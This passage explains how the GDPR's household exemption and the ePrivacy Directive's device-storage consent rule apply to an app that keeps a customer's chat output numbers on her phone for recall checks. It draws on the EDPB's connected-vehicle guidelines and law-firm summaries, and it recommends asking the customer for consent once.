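The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do with data for purely personal reasons. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Connected Vehicles following Public Consultation* explains that the EDPB relies on this exemption in its guidelines on connected cars. By analogy, a customer who keeps her own chats and checks them against a public list doesn't need a legal ground or a retention period.

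The exemption covers the customer, not the company that built the app. The law firm Houthoff notes that, in the EDPB's view, manufacturers and developers keep their GDPR obligations. Regulators nevertheless like this design. The EDPB (2026), for example, advises carmakers to process data inside the car or on the driver's phone whenever possible, instead of sending it elsewhere.

The ePrivacy Directive, a separate law better known for cookie banners, requires consent for storing information on someone's device or accessing information already there (Article 5(3), quoted by Hunton). It exempts storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, summarised on JD Supra, the information need not be personal data, and it doesn't matter who put it on the device. The EDPB lists local processing and unique identifiers among the techniques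 its guidelines discuss, and checking an output number on the phone involves both.

The chain could argue that a customer who turns on recall checks has requested the service, so storing the number is necessary to provide it. That argument would be weaker if the app saved numbers by default. The safer course is to ask the customer once, in plain words, whether she wants the phone to remember the numbers of her answers so that it can warn her about mistakes. Some people will say no, so take-up will be lower than if the app saved numbers by default.
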